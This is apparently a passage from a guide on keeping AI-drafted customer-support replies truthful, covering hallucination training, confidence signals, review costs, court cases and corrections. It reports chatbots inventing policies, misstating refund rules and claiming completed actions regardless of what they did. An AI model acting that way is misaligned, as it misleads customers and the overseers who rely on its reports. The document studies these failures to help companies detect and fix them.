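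The final step halved the rate, but much of that reduction reversed increases from earlier steps. OlaMind improved on the base model by only four points. Two smaller Qwen3 models improved more with the same training, falling from 45.3% to 28.2% and from 41.4% to 25.1%. Some of these gains may come from training and testing with the same kind of judge.

Length can't explain the improvement, even though shorter replies have less room for false claims. The average reply had already shrunk from 212 tokens after step 3 to 163 after step 4, when the rate was 38.6%, and it shrank only to 156 after step 5.

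Gao and colleagues also repeated the last step without the hallucination penalty. The paper gives the hallucination rate for this run as 27.7% in the text and 32.7% in the table, so the penalty lowered the rate by either 8 or 13 points. It lowered dialogue quality only slightly, from 4.07 to 4.03. Changing other parts of the training also raised the hallucination rate, to 23.6% without the reward for correct tool use and to 25.4% with a single stage of reinforcement learning instead of several.

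### What the live tests measured

ByteDance then tested two versions of the model on real users, in community support and livestream support. It split users at random between the existing model and the new one. "Resolved" is the share of sessions that users marked as resolved, and "handed over" is the share that went to a human. The figures are changes from the existing model.

| Setting | Version | Resolved | Handed over | Sessions |
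|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community support | After step 2 | +11.79% | −2.55% | 5,000 |
| Community support | After step 5 | +28.92% | −6.08% | 14,100 |
| Livestreams | After step 2 | +8.10% | −1.88% | 17,600 |
| Livestreams | After step 5 | +18.42% | −7.12% | 8,800 |

None of these differences is likely to be due to chance, but neither measure shows whether the replies were true. The version from step 2 had the highest hallucination rate of any stage on the hard cases (43.9%), yet users marked more of its sessions as resolved and fewer went to staff. Its error rate in live use may have been much lower, but a company that looked only at these two measures would have counted this version as a clear improvement.

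The finished model handed fewer cases to employees than the model it replaced, so training a model not to make false statements doesn't have to increase handovers.

### Instructions in the prompt

Changing a prompt is much cheaper than training a model. The most common instruction is to answer only from the supplied documents. Under this instruction, the model should abstain when the documents don't cover a question, but it may not. Anaokar and colleagues' consumer chatbot had such an instruction and still made errors in most of its simulated conversations. The instruction also doesn't help when the search has missed a relevant rule.

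Allowing a model to say "I don't know" removes one reason to guess, but the model must still detect when it can't answer reliably. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) compared three ways for a model to express its certainty in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it had the option to abstain, and 80% when it had to give a number. A prompt such as "Is anything needed for this answer missing?" may therefore work better than a request for a score, although this is a guess based on one study.

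Asking a model why an answer might be wrong can also help. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), models estimated whether coding agents had succeeded at 100 difficult programming tasks. With an ordinary review prompt, the models rated 72% of the failures as at least 70% likely to have succeeded. With a prompt to look for faults, this fell to 45%, but a system that accepted everything rated 70% or higher would still let through nearly half of the failures.

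Sometimes only the customer can supply the missing fact. If a customer has bought two lamps and writes "I want to return the lamp", the model should ask which one. A single confidence score isn't enough to identify these cases, because a low score could also mean that the shop's rules are complicated.

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) asked models to score their confidence in the next action and, separately, how incomplete the request was. If the incompleteness score reached a set threshold, software made the agent ask a question. Matsnev tested this with five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked necessary details. He measured performance with F1, which combines the share of incomplete requests that prompted a question with the share of questions that were necessary. On the household tasks, average F1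 showed a relative increase of 73% over using a single confidence score. On the shopping tasks, the method did better than the alternatives with all five models.

Most customer emails are probably more complete than Matsnev's tasks, so a larger share of the questions would be unnecessary. An unnecessary question is also more annoying by email, where it may delay the answer by a day. The system should first check the order record for the answer, then ask any remaining questions in one message.

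### How to tell when a model is unsure

A threshold of 0.9 is useful only if the system can estimate how likely a reply is to be right. There are three main signals:

- stated confidence, where the model rates its own answer
- token probabilities, which show how strongly the model favoured the words it wrote
- variation between samples, which shows whether repeated attempts lead to the same result

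A good confidence signal is calibrated, meaning that replies given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and it discriminates, meaning that right replies get higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that gives 80% confidence to every reply and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which replies to hold.

Researchers usually measure discrimination by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful case has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

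In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues asked 15 models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. Calibration, or how closely confidence matches the actual success rate, has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates successes from failures, has generally improved on airline customer-service tasks, but not on GAIA, a test of general research and reasoning.

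Results for individual agents on the airline tasks are weaker. *τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 13 agents with AUROCs from 0.42 to 0.75. Five are below 0.5, though some of this may be noise because there were only 26 tasks. The most accurate agent completed 83.1% of its attempts and was well calibrated, but its AUROC was 0.68, so its confidence would rank a failure above a success in about a third of comparisons between the two. Another agent completed 80.8% with an AUROC of 0.52, so its confidence was almost no help in identifying failed attempts.

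Stated confidence may be a weak guide to accuracy because the internal components that inflate it respond to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether that answer is correct (*Wired for Overconfidence*, 2026). *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested questions about tables, which resemble order look-ups. GPT-4o's average confidence was 99.5%, but it was right only 76.2% of the time. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (AUROC 0.52), so no confidence threshold would have helped much.

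*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compared all three kinds of signal using five models, most of them small. Three of its four test sets were the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench. The averages below use the best version of each signal for each model and test set, so they somewhat overstate how well the signals perform.

| Signal | Extra work per case | Average AUROC |
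|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.63 |
| The model's assessment of its own work | One model call | 0.69 |
| Same closing message in repeated runs | Three more runs and a comparison model | 0.60 |
| Same actions in repeated runs | Three more runs | 0.71 |
| Same outcome in repeated runs, according to an LLM judge | Three more runs and three judge calls | 0.69 |

Closing messages were the weakest signal, probably because an agent can write "Your refund is on its way" whatever it has done. Comparing actions worked better, but it scored only 0.02 higher than self-assessment and needed three more complete runs. As with repeated drafts, agreement doesn't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on only 11% of telecom tasks, where the judge's comparison of outcomes scored 0.34, worse than chance.

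Token probabilities took little compute but gave erratic results. For one model on the telecom tasks, averaging the probabilities of all its turns gave an AUROC of 0.73, while using only the first turn gave 0.23. A company could easily choose a version that tends to rank worse replies as more reliable than better ones. Bouchard and Chauhan recommend testing any signal on the specific model and task before relying on it.

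*TRACER* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combined token probabilities with warning signs in the conversation, such as an agent repeating itself or a tool result that didn't match the agent's action. It gave most weight to the worst moments, because one bad step can ruin an otherwise confident conversation. On τ²-bench, with three models from 2025, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.81, compared with 0.29 to 0.68 for stated confidence and 0.53 to 0.69 for variation in meaning between samples. The combined score should help with agents that get stuck, but a model that smoothly applies the 30-day rule to the kettle order shows none of those warning signs.

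### Hard tasks and bad attempts

Some published scores are much higher. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) cites a predictor with an AUROC of 0.941 on τ²-bench's telecom tasks, but shows that scores like this can come largely from recognising which tasks are hard.

In their example, an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each. It solves one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that always gives the first task a 10% chance of failure and the second a 90% chance has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts. Yet the predictor uses no information about individual attempts, so it can't distinguish the one failure on the easy task from the nine successes.

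To remove this effect, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared successful and failed attempts at the same task by the same model. The predictors they tested scored only 0.50 to 0.55 early in an attempt. Stopping bad attempts early saved computation only once the score reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. They didn't retest the telecom predictor, and most of their data comes from programming, so its score of 0.941 may partly reflect a real ability to detect bad attempts.

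A predictor that only detects hard tasks can help a company decide which types of request to automate, but it can't identify which individual replies about returns are false.

It also matters when a model is asked how confident it is. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had agents state their confidence at every step of long web-research tasks. The final rating had an average AUROC of 0.85, but no signal they tested exceeded 0.60 halfway through. Agents often switched to a different line of search, so their earlier ratings were about an approach they had abandoned. A support system should therefore collect the rating after all the look-ups, when the draft is complete. The AUROC may not be as high in support, where an agent often has less opportunity to confirm its answer.

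### The share answered and the error rate

A higher threshold lowers the error rate but leaves more emails for employees to answer. Suppose the kettle shop receives 1,000 emails about refunds, and a well-calibrated model could answer 880 of them correctly. As before, each correct reply saves $5 and each wrong one costs $45.

| Confidence needed to answer | Emails answered | Wrong replies | Error rate among replies | Net gain |
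|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 120 | 12.0% | −$1,000 |
| 0.5 | 950 | 85 | 8.9% | $500 |
| 0.75 | 850 | 45 | 5.3% | $2,000 |
| 0.9 | 700 | 15 | 2.1% | $2,750 |
| 0.98 | 500 | 5 | 1.0% | $2,250 |

The best of these thresholds is 0.9, as the penalty rule predicts. At 0.98, the shop avoids ten more wrong replies, but employees have to answer another 200 emails, 190 of which the model would have got right.

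This example is optimistic because its confidence scores have an AUROC of about 0.88, close to the best single result in Bouchard and Chauhan's tests and well above their averages. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, answering 700 emails would produce 84 wrong replies instead of 15, and the shop would lose $700. In that case, the shop should improve its retrieval and exact checks before tuning a threshold.

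A company also can't assume that replies a model marks "90%" confident are right 90% of the time. It should have people check a sample of replies for errors, sort them by the model's confidence, and find the confidence level above which the error rate is acceptable. That level may differ between questions about returns and questions about deliveries, and it may shift when the company changes the model or the prompt.

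The obvious objection to all this is that a system that abstains too often is useless. The penalty rule treats abstention as free, but in practice the customer has to wait. If the delay costs the shop $10 in lost goodwill, answering a refund question is worthwhile when:

5p − 45(1 − p) > −10

This lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7. The objection is therefore a good reason to account for the harm of waiting and to test the system on questions it should be able to answer. It doesn't justify guessing whenever the model is unsure, because a customer who waits a day for the right deadline is usually better off than one who gets a wrong deadline immediately.

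### What a good non-answer says

Abstaining doesn't mean sending an email that says only "I don't know". The person who received the kettle as a present and has no order number could get this reply:

"You can return items ordered between 15 November and 24 December until 15 January. Our returns article doesn't say whether you can return a gift without the order number. I have passed your question to a colleague, who will email you by Tuesday."

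The reply tells her what will happen next without hinting at a yes or a no. A percentage such as "I am 70% sure you can return it" would be little help, because she still wouldn't know whether she can return the kettle.

Even this reply contains claims that the system has to check. The log must show that it passed the question on, and the shop must be able to keep the promise of "by Tuesday". If Tuesday falls after 15 January, she could lose the chance to return the item. A model might also add "please keep the original packaging", which sounds helpful but implies a condition that isn't in any of the shop's four rules.

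A model that can't answer a customer's question shouldn't make up an explanation either. In the "Gold Coins" case, an earlier version of OlaMind made up a system policy. Gao and colleagues report that the final version attributed the change to "optimization tests" and made no risky guarantees. Cursor's support bot could have told customers that it had found no explanation for the logouts and had reported them as a possible fault. Such a report would have alerted the company to the bug.

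## Human review, and which replies can go out without it

Some drafts will contain factual errors even after training and automatic checks, and in agent-assist the employee who presses "send" is the last person who can catch them. The best evidence on how well people catch such errors comes from healthcare, where language models draft replies to patients' messages and a clinician decides what to send.

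### Evidence from messages to patients

In 2025, Biro and colleagues ran a simulation with 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-written drafts, which they could edit before "sending". Four drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of these. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician dealt with all four. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the study.

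Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use, so a company can't rely on reviewers' opinions to find out whether review works. Four errors are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely, but most physicians missed each one, so the result didn't come from a single unusual draft.

In a larger study, *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues first built a taxonomy of errors from 1,000 real messages at Stanford Health Care. Physicians and researchers drew up 37 error codes, a model generated 13 more, and a physician split and reorganised them into a final list of 59 codes in five domains: clinical reasoning, communication quality, accessibility, bias, and privacy. The codes range from a wrong name in the greeting to a "missed escalation", where the draft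 fails to direct the patient to more urgent care.

The researchers then built a checker. For each draft, it retrieves up to five similar past messages and the clinicians' replies. One model call checks whether the draft contains an error, and a second assigns the codes. The past replies can reveal local procedures that nobody has formally documented, which a checker that uses only official articles would miss.

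On 100 drafts that a physician also labelled, the past replies raised the checker's sensitivity to individual errors from 29% to 58%. But more than half of its labels were still wrong, and it flagged only 36 drafts, compared with the physician's 57. (The 57% is not a typical error rate, because the researchers picked half of the 100 drafts from those with automatically flagged errors.)

Chen and colleagues also ran the checker on all 1,570 drafts from which those 100 came, and compared the drafts that clinicians used with those they discarded.

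| Drafts | Number | Errors, by the checker's count | Errors per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used | 132 | 36 | 0.27 |
| Discarded | 1,438 | 989 | 0.69 |

Obvious faults, such as incomplete answers, another patient's data and wrong names, were less common among the used drafts. Some subtle faults were slightly more common: missed escalations by 1.1 percentage points and incorrect clinical guidelines by 0.9. The used drafts contained only 36 errors, so a few cases could account for these differences, but the pattern fits the researchers' expectation that clinicians would notice surface flaws and overlook errors of reasoning.

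Careful selection explains only part of the protection. The clinicians discarded 92% of the drafts, which removed 96% of the errors, but discarding the same number at random would have removed about 92% of them. A support team that sends most of its drafts would have to catch errors by reading the drafts.

The physicians' heavy editing doesn't show that they were catching errors either. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In live pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they did use. An employee can likewise shorten the email about the kettle order and soften its tone but leave the $90 refund in place.

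### What applies to customer support

The two-thirds miss rate doesn't apply directly to the kettle shop. Errors should be easier to catch there, because the employee can compare a refund with two prices and four rules, while a physician may have to notice that a draft ignores a possible diagnosis. But it is hard to stay alert when errors are rare. In the simulation, 22% of the drafts were faulty, whereas the shop's employee reads more than 80 sound drafts for every false one if automatic checks have already cut the error rate to 1.2%.

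In both settings, the reviewer has to consult something outside the text, since a false draft can read as well as a true one.

Reviewers also need time to check facts, and AI drafts may not save them much. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes an NYU study in which drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply, a gain that reviewing and editing might cancel out. C4TBH's *AI drafts for patient portal replies may increase primary care clinician editing burden* describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, which found that drafts could add editing work. If a support team's reply times fall sharply after it introduces AI drafts, managers should check whether employees are still verifying the facts.

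### Making errors easier to catch

The patient studies did not test better ways to review drafts, but their results suggest where reviewers need help.

The review screen can show the relevant line of the article or order record beside each claim, so the employee only has to compare them. This helps catch invented rules, because they will have no source beside them. But it could make a wrong refusal look more convincing, because an employee checking "We accept returns within 30 days" would see an article that gives exactly that limit. The screen should therefore also list rules that apply to the order but are missing from the draft. For example, code can find the holiday rule from the order date.

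The review screen should highlight amounts, dates and promises, especially where a figure differs from the record or from an earlier email in the thread. For the over-generous draft, it could show "$90 to card" beside the returns function's result of "$40 to card, $45 store credit".

The screen can also show a checklist of what the reply must contain, such as store credit for a sale item. Chen and colleagues note that omissions are hard to catch because busy clinicians have to go beyond the patient's question and apply other checklists themselves.

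When a mistake would be expensive, the employee can decide the outcome and enter it before reading the draft. Someone who has already entered "$40 and $45" is less likely to accept a draft that says $90 because it sounds plausible. This takes nearly as long as answering without a model, so it makes sense only for a small share of emails.

The company can measure how many errors reviewers catch by adding drafts with known errors to the queue at random. The software must stop these drafts from going out, even if the employee approves them. If reviewers catch 10 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. If they catch 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. The planted errors should resemble real ones, because a team that spots every misspelt name may still miss a mistake about the holiday rule. The company should also count how often reviewers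 reject or spoil a correct draft, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

Human review works only if the employee has time to do it. An employee paid $30 an hour can spend two minutes on a review that costs $1. That is enough time to check two amounts against an order, but not to work out which of three conflicting articles applies. A target for replies per hour can easily cut the two minutes to ten seconds.

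### When a review pays for itself

Suppose 1.2% of drafts are still false after the automatic checks, a review costs $1, and reviewers catch half of the errors. The average saving per review is:

error rate × share of errors caught × cost of a false reply

If a false reply costs $50, the expected saving from reviewing a reply is 0.012 × 0.5 × $50 = $0.30, so a $1 review loses money. If a false reply costs $500, the saving is $3 and the review is worth it. The review breaks even when a false reply costs about $167.

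That point depends on how good the reviewers are. If they catch only a third of the errors, as in the simulation, it rises to $250. It also rises to about $250 if they catch half but introduce a new error into one in every 500 correct drafts.

Whether review pays depends even more on the type of request. In the earlier example, the automatic checker let through 2 false replies among 893 about deliveries, and 20 among 830 about returns. If reviewers catch half of the false replies, a $1 review of a delivery reply pays only if an error costs more than $893. For returns, the figure is $83. The shop would lose money unnecessarily by reviewing either every reply or none.

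The shop also has to decide whose losses to count. Wrongly refusing the kettle return costs the customer $85 in cash and credit, but saves the shop that money in the short run. If the shop counts only its own losses, it may conclude that wrong refusals are harmless and review only generous replies. The calculation should include the customer's losses, along with the employee's time spent correcting the error, lost business and any legal costs.

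### What the average leaves out

An average cost of $50 per false reply can hide a serious risk. If 99 out of 100 false replies cost $20 each and the other costs $3,020, the average is still $50. Based on that average, reviewing every email isn't worthwhile, but reviewing the few that could lead to the $3,020 loss might be. These could include messages about an injury, a threatened lawsuit or a large payment. The shop should identify them by subject before the model writes anything, since the danger may not be apparent from the draft.

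The calculation also treats each false reply as independent of the others, but one outdated article can put the same false deadline into hundreds of emails. Suppose 400 customers are due to receive the wrong date of 31 January, and each error costs $50, for a total of $20,000. The shop reviews a random 5% of its replies, and reviewers catch half of the errors they see, so each false reply has a 2.5% chance of being caught. On average, 39 go out before a reviewer catches one. If the shop then corrects the article at once, the average loss is about $1,950.

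So random sampling can be worth doing even when reviewing every reply isn't, if someone corrects the source of the error and not just the draft. At least some of the sample has to go to someone who knows the current policy, because reviewers who rely on the outdated article will approve the wrong date.

### Sorting the replies

The kettle shop could combine these considerations in a simple set of release rules.

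| Message | Who sends the reply | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Where is my order?" | The system, with random sampling | Code inserts the tracking status, and most mistakes are cheap |
| A return that the returns function approves in full | The system, with random sampling | Code works out the deadline and amounts and compares them with the draft |
| A return that the system wants to refuse | An employee, after review | A customer who believes a false refusal may not write again |
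| A gift return without an order number | An employee, who writes the answer | The shop has no written rule |
| An injury caused by the kettle | An employee with the authority to handle it | A mistake could be very expensive |

A request type should be in the "system" rows only if its measured error rate on the shop's own messages is acceptable. If the policy, the model or the prompt changes, the request type should be removed from those rows until a new sample shows that the rate is still acceptable. As a compromise, the system can hold finished emails for an hour so that an employee who finds a false rule can stop the ones still waiting.

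### Who is responsible for a false reply

The best-known decision on a chatbot's factual error is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case heard by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

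Moffatt bought two tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the reduction on 17 November, but Air Canada refused. On 5 February, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later, an employee admitted that the answer contained "misleading words", pointed to the linked page and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

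The claim succeeded as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. The company must owe the customer a duty of care, make an untrue or misleading statement, and make it negligently. The customer must reasonably rely on the statement and suffer a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that the correct policy was one click away. Rivers answered that customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another, or to check one against the other. The airline also relied on its contract terms but did not supply them.

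Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02. The damages should have been C$670.88 by the decision's own figures, because two of its sums are each wrong by C$10. Even a careful person can make an addition error, which is a good reason to have code calculate amounts.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, because it came from a small-claims tribunal. It also doesn't establish that a language model made the mistake, because Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked. The tribunal required only reasonable care, so a company with records showing that it had tested its system, checked its replies and corrected known faults would have a better defence than Air Canada, which showed no such care.

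Cases about general AI assistants raise different questions, because the provider isn't describing its own refunds or prices. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon learned that this was untrue, and the court found that, given OpenAI's warnings, a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the output as fact.

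The Hangzhou Internet Court in China also ruled for the provider, in a case that became widely known in January 2026. An AI assistant had given a user wrong information about a university and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The court held that the promise did not bind the company, since an AI system cannot make commitments of its own, and that the provider would be liable only if it was at fault. In Germany, by contrast, the Hamburg Regional Court treated a false statement by xAI's chatbot Grok as the company's own. In September 2025 it issued an interim injunction against xAI over the statement, which concerned how the campaign group Campact was funded.

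The two rulings in favour of providers may not protect a shop. Customers have good reason to think that a shop's support address can state its return deadline, while a user has little reason to think that an AI company authorised its assistant to offer 100,000 yuan. A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" is also unlikely to help much, since even a link to the correct policy was not enough in Air Canada's case. But laws differ between countries, and none of these three cases concerned a company's support bot.

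### New York City's proposed rule

On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule specifically on automated customer service. It scheduled a public hearing for 19 November. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm alert published two days before the hearing date, lists the rule as still proposed.

According to *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026), the rule would apply to any company doing business in the city and would cover systems in which technology handles all or "substantially all" of the communication. An autonomous email reply seems to fit that description. A draft that an employee approves without reading is harder to classify.

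Under the rules described in Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*, a company would commit a deceptive trade practice if it did not clearly tell consumers at the start that they were not dealing with a human. An AI-written email signed "Sam", with no other explanation, would presumably break this rule.

According to Sundaram's summary, the proposal would also require a system to avoid repeatedly sending customers to menus that don't answer their questions or responding with irrelevant or incorrect information. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's more detailed account, uses the phrase "repeatedly and unreasonably". The main target seems to be a pattern of bad service, so one mistaken date might not be a violation, but the same mistaken date in 400 emails could well be.

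Reports differ on the right to reach a person. Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, describes a duty to connect customers quickly with a human if the chatbot can't help. Brinsa describes a less strict duty. The city would presume that a company with no route to a person is breaking the rule, but the company could try to prove otherwise. A single step such as "Press 0" and an estimated waiting time would be enough. If no employee is free, the company could offer an alternative, such as an email address or a callback within a stated time.

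At least once a year, companies would also have to count how many automated interactions they resolved without a transfer to a human, and how many involved a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second count is a useful check on the first because it includes customers who come back after a bad answer. But it would miss many factual errors in email, because customers who believe a false reply may not write again within 72 hours.

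Fines would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that. Brinsa adds that violators would owe restitution to the customers they harmed. The department can already sue companies under the city's consumer protection law, but it can't challenge an "unconscionable" practice without first making a rule about it, according to WilmerHale.

Under the proposal's widest provision, using or relying on a technology would not be a defence against any law or rule the department enforces. The tribunal in the Air Canada case reasoned similarly. New York agencies had taken the same position in a joint statement in September, but the proposal would make it part of the rules.

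From 1 January 2027, customers in California will have the right to speak to a human agent within 15 minutes of asking, or at a scheduled time within one business day, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica. A company that sends replies without review will therefore still need enough staff to deal with customers who question them.

### After a false reply has gone out

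A company should prepare for corrections before it sends its first automatic reply. It should label each AI-written email as such and include a simple way to reach a person, whether or not the law requires it. The label helps customers see that it is reasonable to question the answer, though a false statement can still harm them.

For every reply, the system should store:

- the text that the customer received
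- the articles and versions that the model read
- the account facts and tool results at that moment
- the versions of the model and the prompt
- the results of the checks, and the name of any employee who approved the draft

With these records, an employee who reads "your website told me 90 days" should be able to look up what the chatbot wrote, then search for other customers who got the same false answer. Moffatt first asked for the refund in November, but the airline admitted the chatbot's mistake only after receiving the screenshot 80 days later.

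Suppose an employee at the kettle shop discovers on 10 January that an old article still gives 31 January as the return deadline. The log lists every reply that used that version of the article, and a text search finds replies that mention the date. The shop first corrects or removes the article and stops any waiting replies that contain the error. It then writes to the affected customers, starting with those who could still miss the real deadline of 15 January:

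"On 3 December we told you that you could return your order until 31 January. The correct deadline is 15 January, but because the mistake was ours, we will accept your return until 31 January. You don't need to do anything to keep this extension."

The email repeats the false statement so that the customer knows what has changed. Honouring the later date will probably cost the shop less than arguing with customers who relied on it. The shop also has to record the extension in each order, or its returns function will reject parcels that arrive after 15 January.

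False refusals need a different correction. The customer may have thrown away the packaging or given the kettle to someone else, so the shop should reopen the case and offer a remedy that is still useful. If the shop wrongly refused a return in December and finds the mistake in February, telling the customer that they may return the order until 15 January doesn't help, because the deadline has passed.

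An invented policy is harder to trace because no article contains it. The shop can search its sent emails for the same wording or similar meanings, but the model may have phrased the rule differently each time, so employees should also read a sample of replies to the same question from the same period. If they find more versions of the rule, they can widen the search.

The false emails can cause new errors if past tickets feed the company's search system, because the model may retrieve one of its own mistakes and base a new reply on it. The company should mark those replies as wrong, remove them from the search index and add the correction to each customer's thread. It should then run the original questions through the system again to check that it no longer gives the old answer.
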